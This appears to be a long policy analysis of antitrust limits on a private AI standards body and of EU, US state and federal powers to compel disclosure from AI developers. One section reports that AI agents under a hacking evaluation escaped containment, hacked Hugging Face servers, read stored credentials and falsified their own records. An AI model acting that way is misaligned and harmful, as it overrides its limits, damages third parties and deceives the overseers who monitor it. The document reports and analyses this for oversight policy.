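The closest precedent is Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC, which the Supreme Court decided in 1941. The Guild's members designed and made dresses. To stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, they agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies. They made more than 60% of the dresses that sold for $10.75 or more wholesale, so shops could hardly do without them. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the members threatened to stop selling to them.

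The Guild also had many of the enforcement tools an AI standards body would want. It sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, audited its members' books, fined members that sold to blacklisted shops, and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to stop, and the Court agreed unanimously. The Guild argued that its methods were reasonable and necessary to prevent copying, but the Court held that the FTC was right not to hear evidence on this. It called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for commerce and punished those who broke them.

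The comparison with an AI body is imperfect because the Guild was protecting its members' sales, while AI developers can point to a danger to the public. Courts have also become more lenient towards private associations. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. Expelling a developer for hiding its compute would therefore carry much less legal risk than organising a boycott of its cloud provider.

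The exception for market power still matters, because the members of an AI body might control much of the computing that other developers rent. In a 1961 case, a manufacturer said that gas companies had refused to supply gas for its burners because their trade association had not approved them, and the Supreme Court let it sue. Cloud companies that agreed to refuse chips to any developer without the body's seal would invite the same claim. This limits how valuable membership can become, because making the seal more necessary for doing business gives developers more to lose by leaving but also makes it easier for an excluded company to sue.

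### Can competitors share the information at all?

*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the main distinction courts draw under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects (known as per se illegality). They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. An agreement to share safety information would normally fall under the rule of reason, while an agreement to slow down model development might count as a restriction of output.

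The federal agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds this a useful precedent for sharing incident reports and model vulnerabilities, but less so for discussing capabilities, training investment or release dates. A quarterly compute report is also riskier, because a rival could use it to guess when a new model will appear. The body could reduce this risk by letting only independent staff see the reports and giving members only industry totals. Each member should also continue to decide for itself when to release a model.

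In April 2026, before the developers' plan became public, Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the division monitored information-sharing between AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

### The cartel complaint and the official response

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the large developers of forming a cartel, objects to both their request for relief from antitrust law and their wish to write the rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he recalls that in 1975 the SEC gave special recognition to three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for others to earn it. The firms earned their income from the companies whose bonds they rated. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to mortgage securities that helped cause the financial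 crisis. Gomez leaves out that the SEC recognised a few more firms in between, which then disappeared through mergers. The comparison still applies to the Standards Authority's plan to accredit auditors, since the audited companies would both pay the auditors and run the body that approves them.

Gomez has a commercial interest in this, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. He proposes instead that the public and government find solutions in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

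Four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit on 18 September, within a week of Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown and a "narrow waiver" for safety conversations. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements made on the same day, which seems weak evidence of an agreement. A body whose members met regularly to discuss testing and release would give future plaintiffs more evidence.

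No federal antitrust agency appears to have given an opinion on the Standards Authority itself, but officials have commented on the proposed waiver. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because they were "asking for barriers to entry". Two days later Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", but that none had asked for one. The administration was considering an update to the 2014 guidance, according to *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026).

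Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's Chris Lehane had said in September that the three companies planning the Authority could discuss safety without a waiver.

President Trump was more encouraging when he announced the White House Accord on 29 September, saying he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). His encouragement offers the companies little legal protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, holding that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity.

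### Replies from antitrust lawyers

Many antitrust specialists think a carefully designed body can operate under existing law. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), almost none of the experts asked about coordinated slowdowns wanted Congress to pass an exemption, but most saw value in guidance from the agencies. One thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns within the current rules, while another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

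Safety alone is a weak antitrust defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. One of the Chamber's experts reads the case as arguably barring courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. The Authority would do better to argue that its standards help competition, for instance by giving customers reliable information for comparing models.

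Several of the experts recommend a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would currently challenge a proposed arrangement. The Authority could submit its rules on audits, compute reports and expulsion before the Authority opens. A favourable letter would not stop private parties or states from suing, but a court might find the letter persuasive.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives standards organisations some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their work in developing standards and testing whether products meet them. If an organisation notifies the antitrust agencies, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses from it, rather than three times that amount. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process, which a body run by three developers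 would struggle to show. The protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part, and it probably wouldn't cover fining a developer for hiding a data centre.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a LawAI paper, suggests organising individual engineers instead of companies. The Supreme Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason to professional standards that it might otherwise have condemned outright. For this treatment, a standard would have to come from a professional body like the American Medical Association, not directly affect prices or output, and correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge a professional's work. A code that forbade engineers to build unsafe AI might qualify. The paper claims that this argument is plausible, not that it would win in court.

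Such an association could also require its members to answer questions about their employers' projects, which would give investigators the inside witnesses that an association of companies lacks. But AI engineers, unlike doctors and lawyers, do not need a licence to work, so an engineer expelled for refusing to answer could keep the same job.

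## What can governments already compel AI developers to disclose?

Governments can already demand some of the records that a private standards body would have to bargain for. Some laws require developers to report specified information, and others let officials choose what to ask for and punish developers that do not answer. Under a reporting duty, the developer decides whether an event or test must be reported, whereas officials with investigative powers can make that judgement themselves if they know enough to ask the right question. The European Union has both reporting duties and investigative powers for AI. American states have written reporting duties for AI developers and can also investigate them under general consumer law. The US federal government has strong general powers but has rarely used them on AI safety.

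### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell models in Europe. Its strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is reviewing that threshold, which is a tenth of the one in Google's proposal. The 40,000 rented chips in the earlier example would pass it after

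10^25 ÷ (40,000 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or about three days.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and keep technical documentation, including a record of the compute used in training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for that documentation at any time. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have also signed a code of practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, and they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

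These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91*, it can now demand a developer's documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

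If the answers are inadequate, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access to source code. Under a regulation that took effect on 10 August, the Commission can demand much more, including a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the systems that host it, and at least the level of access that the developer's own employees have, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were looking at. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had to ask OpenAI for each dataset.

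The same regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. This protects independence but could make it harder to appoint the people with the most experience testing frontier models, since most of them gained it by working with developers.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or withdraw a model from the European market. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a developer breaks the rules, refuses a request for information, gives a misleading answer or denies access to a model. Unlike Manchester City at the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a developer therefore cannot count on a smaller penalty for hiding evidence than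 for breaking the rules, although the Commission has to keep each fine proportionate.

A developer with worldwide sales of $30 billion faces a maximum fine of $900 million. To deter a breach worth $200 million to the developer, the Commission would have to catch at least 22% (200 ÷ 900) of such breaches and impose the maximum fine each time. A private body whose membership is worth $500 million to the developer would have to catch 40%. The developer can escape the Commission's fines only by giving up its European sales.

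Articles 91 and 92 apply only to the developer and its representative in Europe, which is their main weakness for finding undisclosed arrangements. The Commission cannot use them to make a cloud provider, a bank or a former employee answer questions about someone else's model. It also cannot use them to search offices or question staff under oath. The Commission could ask a developer to list every site where it trained a model and fine it for leaving one out, but it would need another source to discover the omission.

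### How the Commission has used its powers

Until August, the Commission depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced a similar agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Both companies briefed the Commission in July after their models hacked other organisations.

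The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than four weeks after its powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies. About ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer safety questions covering security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models after release. Most of the others had to explain what data they had trained on. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

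On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The reports evidently covered particular events but not how common they were, which an investigator needs to know to tell an accident from a pattern.

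Both companies had answered the second set of questions by 24 November. The Commission obtained two rounds of answers in under three months, while the Premier League needed 23 months to get an order for Manchester City's documents. Outsiders cannot judge whether the answers were complete. 黃 (2026) reported in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* that a Commission spokesperson refused to reveal the number of incidents.

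The European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. As of 6 December, it had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it had fined nobody. It can use its investigative powers before opening proceedings, so a formal case would matter mainly as a step towards a fine.

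The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, and it has since gained a 38-person enforcement team. It also prefers to start with informal talks with developers, called "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". The AI Office turns to its formal powers when these talks fail. This saves time with a cooperative developer, but a developer with something to hide could use the talks to learn what the AI Office already knows.

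### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were.

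SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

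Developers report to the state as well as the public. They must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If anyone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries cover models that customers never see, but they contain only the developer's account of its own assessment.

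Two less prominent provisions of SB 53 would help an investigator. The first bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a developer is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that promised a test, skipped it and then claimed to have complied would violate this ban. The second lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes but requires it to keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general, who alone can sue under SB 53, has a general power to subpoena documents and witnesses and could use it to request that version.

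Penalties under California's SB 53 are small, at most $1 million per violation. If a developer could earn $200 million by skipping a month of tests, the fines alone would not deter it, even if it were sure to be caught, unless the state could prove 200 separate violations. The threat of bad publicity and private lawsuits probably deters developers more.

By July 2026, California had not required any developer to hire an independent auditor, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The bill the committee was considering would set up a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, but would not itself require developers to be audited.

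New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The act also creates an office to oversee developers in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and so has more experience of examining companies than an emergency-management agency does. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

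Illinois's SB 315 is the third state measure in this group. OpenAI wants Congress to build a national law on the "common requirements" it sees in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If a third state collected similar reports, investigators would have another set of statements to compare, but the developer would have written all of them.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblower rules affect how much officials can learn about skipped tests. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and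 brief their directors every quarter. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who knows about a missing evaluation would qualify. The engineer who moved data to the secretly rented chips and the lawyer who drafted the rental contract probably would not. They would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who tell the government about suspected legal violations. Renting chips in secret is not illegal in itself, so the employee would need to know that the developer had also broken a rule, perhaps by making a false statement about the model.

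New York's general labour law is broader in some respects. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not any law has been broken.

The EU's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees, and an employer cannot use a confidentiality agreement to override it. People can report directly to a public authority. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco, whose employer could dismiss them under American law.

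None of these laws gives much protection to someone who reports only to a private standards body.

### Federal powers

No federal agency has a general duty to collect safety information from AI developers, but two older laws would allow the government to demand it. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business, conduct and relations with other companies, usually under oath. The FTC does not need to suspect a violation, and it can question suppliers as well as developers. Only a few kinds of company are exempt, including banks and telephone carriers.

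In January 2024 the FTC used this power to examine secret arrangements over compute, sending orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had gained shares of the developers' revenue or equity and some rights to be consulted or to control decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services, and the partners could obtain sensitive technical and business information. Both sides of each contract had to answer, so the FTC could compare their accounts, something the European Commission cannot do under Article 91.

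The FTC's study was about competition, not safety, and it took too long to catch a dangerous model before its release. The FTC cannot publish trade secrets it obtains through such orders. It normally needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more companies, although there are few enough frontier developers to stay below that number. A company that ignores an order faces a penalty of several hundred dollars a day, which is trivial for a frontier developer, but the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

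When the FTC suspects unfair or deceptive conduct, it can demand documents and testimony from anyone who may have relevant information. It opened such an investigation into OpenAI in 2023. If a developer advertised a safety test it had skipped, the FTC could make the same demands of the developer and its contractors.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from "any person" when this is necessary to administer the act, which exists to secure supplies for national defence. Refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The power lapses unless Congress periodically renews this part of the act.

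President Biden used the act in October 2023 to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the results of safety tests and how they protected their models' weights. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second. At the H100's peak speed, a cluster would reach this with

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips.

The cluster rule would not have covered the 40,000 rented chips, so their owner would have had nothing to report, and the government would have depended on the developer to report the 29-day run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The statute did not change, so a president could order similar reports without new legislation if the power is in force. A developer might argue that routine safety reports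 have too little to do with defence supplies for the statute to cover them. No court settled that question while the order was in place.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cannot compel AI developers to disclose information. It has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements dating from 2024, so it cannot demand a developer's test logs or a list of its other models.

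The table shows how much each law could help officials find an undisclosed arrangement. "Reports" means the developer must disclose information without being asked, and "investigates" means officials can choose what to demand.

| Law or arrangement | How officials learn | Compute | Evaluation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting duties | Reports | Models above 10^25 FLOP and the compute used | Model reports from developers that signed the code | Serious incidents |
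| EU Articles 91 and 92 | Investigates | The developer's records, but not its suppliers' | Test records, plus the Commission's own tests | Internal safeguards; coverage of unreleased models is disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Reports | No direct duty | Summaries for released models | Frameworks, critical incidents, internal-use summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Reports | No direct duty to report a rental deal | Published safety information | Frameworks and incidents within 72 hours |
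| FTC section 6(b) | Investigates | Contracts, from both the developer and its supplier | Written answers, if the FTC asks | Written answers, if the FTC asks |
| State consumer-protection subpoenas | Investigates | Records relevant to a suspected violation | Same | Same |
| Defense Production Act section 705 | Investigates | Any person's records, if needed for national defence | Same | Same |
| CAISI agreements | Consent | Nothing, unless offered | Tests of the models it receives | Whatever the developer shares |

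The investigative powers in the table apply to the most arrangements, but officials have used them least on AI safety. The state laws provide regular information without anyone opening a case, but they barely cover compute.

### Did these laws cover the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI is based in California, but the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under the state's SB 53, as Goyal and colleagues point out. SB 53 applies to frontier models whether or not the public can use them, but the attack did not meet the law's four-part definition of a critical safety incident.

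| What a developer must report | How it applies to the attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | The agents injured nobody |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but they injured nobody |
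| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth part excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because the agents were taking a test. But the test, ExploitGym, measured hacking, not deception, and some agents falsified their own records. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. A stricter reading of the law might therefore have required a report, if the deception also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had to make that judgement first, and the Office of Emergency Services could not have questioned it without knowing about the attack.

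*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the narrower law a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits. It would also have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model autonomously did something its user had not requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attack would have fitted that definition better, though OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk.

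OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack closely fits this description. Investigators could use the monitoring records, but the state would learn of an incident promptly only if the amendment also required developers to report what they found.

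The European rules have almost the opposite weakness. The code of practice plainly asks developers to report events like a serious cyberattack, but the duty begins once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that ran most of the agents. The Commission would have an easier case about the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest and was not an internal-only prototype.

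OpenAI could also rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not apply to those activities. According to 黃, an unnamed Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the European market, and noted that Hugging Face has European customers. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which may help the Commission. But the Act uses that phrase for trials deliberately run outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a closed environment. The exemption probably covers the test, though the Commission could still claim that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of the models it sells.

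Using a model internally can count as placing it on the market. If a developer builds a general-purpose model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model generally counts as being on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights does not apply to models with systemic risk. A powerful model that staff in Europe used every day to write code might therefore be covered. It is much harder to apply this rule to a research prototype running a test in the United States.

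If the Commission fines either company, the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision and cancel the fine, so the question of how far the Act reaches may stay open for years. Meanwhile, the Commission has obtained answers about the attack without settling that question. A developer that wants to contest the Act's reach has to decide whether to risk a fine by refusing to answer.

American states used their general powers instead. Fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama issued a subpoena a few weeks later. With a subpoena, a state can demand internal messages about the staff decisions that METR and Redwood had no mandate to assess. The states could act only because the attack had become public.

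### Information clauses in the bills before Congress

Four federal proposals would change what developers have to disclose, but none is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, in June 2026. The other three are Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. These three would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, so reports under SB 53 could continue alongside federal ones.

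The proposals differ in how information would reach the regulator. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could refuse an applicant that withheld its test results, without having to prove that the missing results were bad. A developer that kept its strongest model for internal use would not need approval, so it would not have this incentive to disclose.

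The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch internal models in use and notice when a test had not been run, which an agency waiting for an application could not do. They would not automatically see a contract with a cloud provider or a run on another company's machines. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. People who sue could demand the developer's documents and ask the court to subpoena its suppliers, but only after they know they have been harmed. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

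The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could find through evaluations that a model was dangerous, but it would have fewer rules for judging a developer that skipped a test or shortened its testing period. Developers would therefore have fewer violations to hide from federal inspectors, who would have less reason to request the records.

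## Would statutory information-gathering powers work better, and who should hold them?

The case for Congress creating new powers to demand information from AI developers depends on four claims. First, developers and their suppliers hold the evidence that matters. Second, a developer is least likely to share it voluntarily when it has something to hide. Third, a private body cannot impose a penalty larger than membership is worth, because the member can resign. Fourth, only a law binds companies that resign or never joined, such as cloud providers. The evidence so far supports all four, but the objections to them affect what the law should say and who should hold the powers.

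### Developers and their suppliers hold the evidence

Few people dispute this claim, but some doubt that officials could use the evidence if they had it. Thomas points out that some of it is tacit knowledge held by insiders, which no order for documents will produce. Government rules on pay and hiring also make it hard to recruit people who could interpret the rest. He puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. In a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy called testing talent the scarcest resource and warned that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argued that most of the measurement methods and assessors that OpenAI's blueprint depends on do not exist yet.

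These are serious problems for a regulator that has to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They matter much less for finding an undisclosed arrangement. An accountant with a developer's bank statements could discover that it rented 40,000 chips, and it takes little expertise to see that a test log is empty. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that testing a model can show that it has crossed a danger threshold, while examining the developer can show that nobody ran the tests. Fifty examiners at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, less than the $72 million in rent for the hidden training run in the earlier example.

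Collecting the evidence in one place also creates a security risk. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every laboratory's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem FINRA has never had. Governments have a poor record of protecting sensitive data. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had taken the records of about 21.5 million people. ARI would keep developers' filings confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, but neither measure would protect the filings from hackers.

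The better safeguard is to collect less. An investigator looking for a hidden training run needs contracts, bills and job records, not the model's weights, and can read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises. Companies may accept this more readily than the objection suggests. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reports that no affected AI company opposed the basic idea of the Biden administration's reporting rule when the Commerce Department asked for comments. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed secure handling. But developers would probably resist an order to hand over internal messages much more than a requirement to file quarterly reports.

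### Developers withhold consent when they have something to hide

Reviewers who rely on consent sometimes get more information than an order would produce. OpenAI let METR and Redwood return twice and gave them better data each time, partly because it wanted people to believe their report. A developer that expects compulsory demands might send every answer through its lawyers, or stop its staff from writing frank assessments that an investigator could later read. Outside reviewers would bear much of the resulting loss of candour.

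Aviation, Dario Amodei's model for AI, deals with the problem by keeping some reports away from the officials who impose penalties. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can subpoena witnesses and records, but pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days. The protection in ARI's blueprint is narrower. A developer could correct errors in its filings in good faith, and the government could not penalise it just for making a truthful disclosure. But a developer that admitted skipping a test could presumably still be penalised for skipping it.

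Compulsory powers can also encourage developers to volunteer information, because hiding it becomes riskier. Suppose a developer faces a fine of $900 million if officials catch it concealing a breach and $100 million if it reports the breach itself. If officials catch 5% of concealed breaches, concealment costs an average of

0.05 × $900 million = $45 million

and the developer stays silent. If access to records raises their success rate to 25%, the average cost is $225 million, and a developer that cares only about money will report itself. Confidential reporting and compulsory powers therefore support each other, provided that the discount for reporting is large enough.

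### Members can leave

A company can also put itself beyond the reach of a national law, and some leading developers are already in China. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, calls the regulator that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argues that models would have to wait for approval and that American companies would lose ground to Chinese rivals that face no such constraint (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

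The risk of queues is a good objection to any system that approves models before release, especially one with a small staff. A power to demand records need not delay a release, since officials can read a compute contract while the model is on sale. Answering these demands also costs very little compared with training a model.

Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Thomas would forbid cloud hosts and resellers to offer a foreign model in the United States until the American body had certified it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to run, so they have no reason to seek certification. The supervising agency would instead keep a register of cleared open-weight models, some tested at public expense, and companies using one would attest that they had not weakened its safeguards. Thomas concedes that this would control businesses better than individuals. The register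 would also reveal little about how a model was made, since a tester can measure its abilities but cannot see its developer's contracts. To get that information, American officials would have to threaten to exclude developers from the market. Such a threat gave the PCAOB access to Chinese audit firms, but only after more than a decade.

A law that applies to every company may burden those too small to pose much risk, so most proposals set a threshold. The threshold determines which hidden training runs officials may ask about. Thomas would cover any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP. ARI adds a second condition, that the company spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic would start at 10^25 FLOP but require either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. A start-up whose only training was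 the $72 million run would fall under Thomas's plan but not the other two.

A fixed cost threshold can also become outdated quickly. Winter and Bullock note that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of a covered model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers instead of individual models. This would help investigators because they could ask about a rented data centre without first showing that it had produced a covered model.

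### Only a law binds outsiders

Some existing laws already bind cloud providers, but they have limits. Arbitrators can summon a provider only in a dispute between members, the FTC took a year to study cloud partnerships, and the president must tie a demand for records to defence supplies. A new law could give one agency a clear safety purpose and a short deadline.

The greater worry is that an agency might abuse that power. According to Winter and Bullock, the Department of War appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so no agency is insulated from politics. An official who wanted to harass a company could overwhelm it with requests or leak its embarrassing messages.

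Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of the risk of abuse. They consider information powers much harder to abuse, though not risk-free. Anthropic suggests several limits on a regulator's power to impose remedies, including making it go to court and treat developers consistently. Similar limits would work for information powers. The agency could put the same routine questions to every covered developer, state its purpose when it asks for more, and need a judge's order to enforce a disputed demand. These limits would slow an honest investigator a little, but that seems acceptable. Separate constitutional limits apply to giving such powers to a private body.

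### An agency that investigates for a private body

The simplest way to keep coercive power with the government is to give an agency the power to demand records and let it share its findings with the private body. The private body would write standards and run or accredit audits. When an audit's results seemed inconsistent, the private body would ask the agency to investigate, as the PCAOB can ask the SEC for a subpoena.

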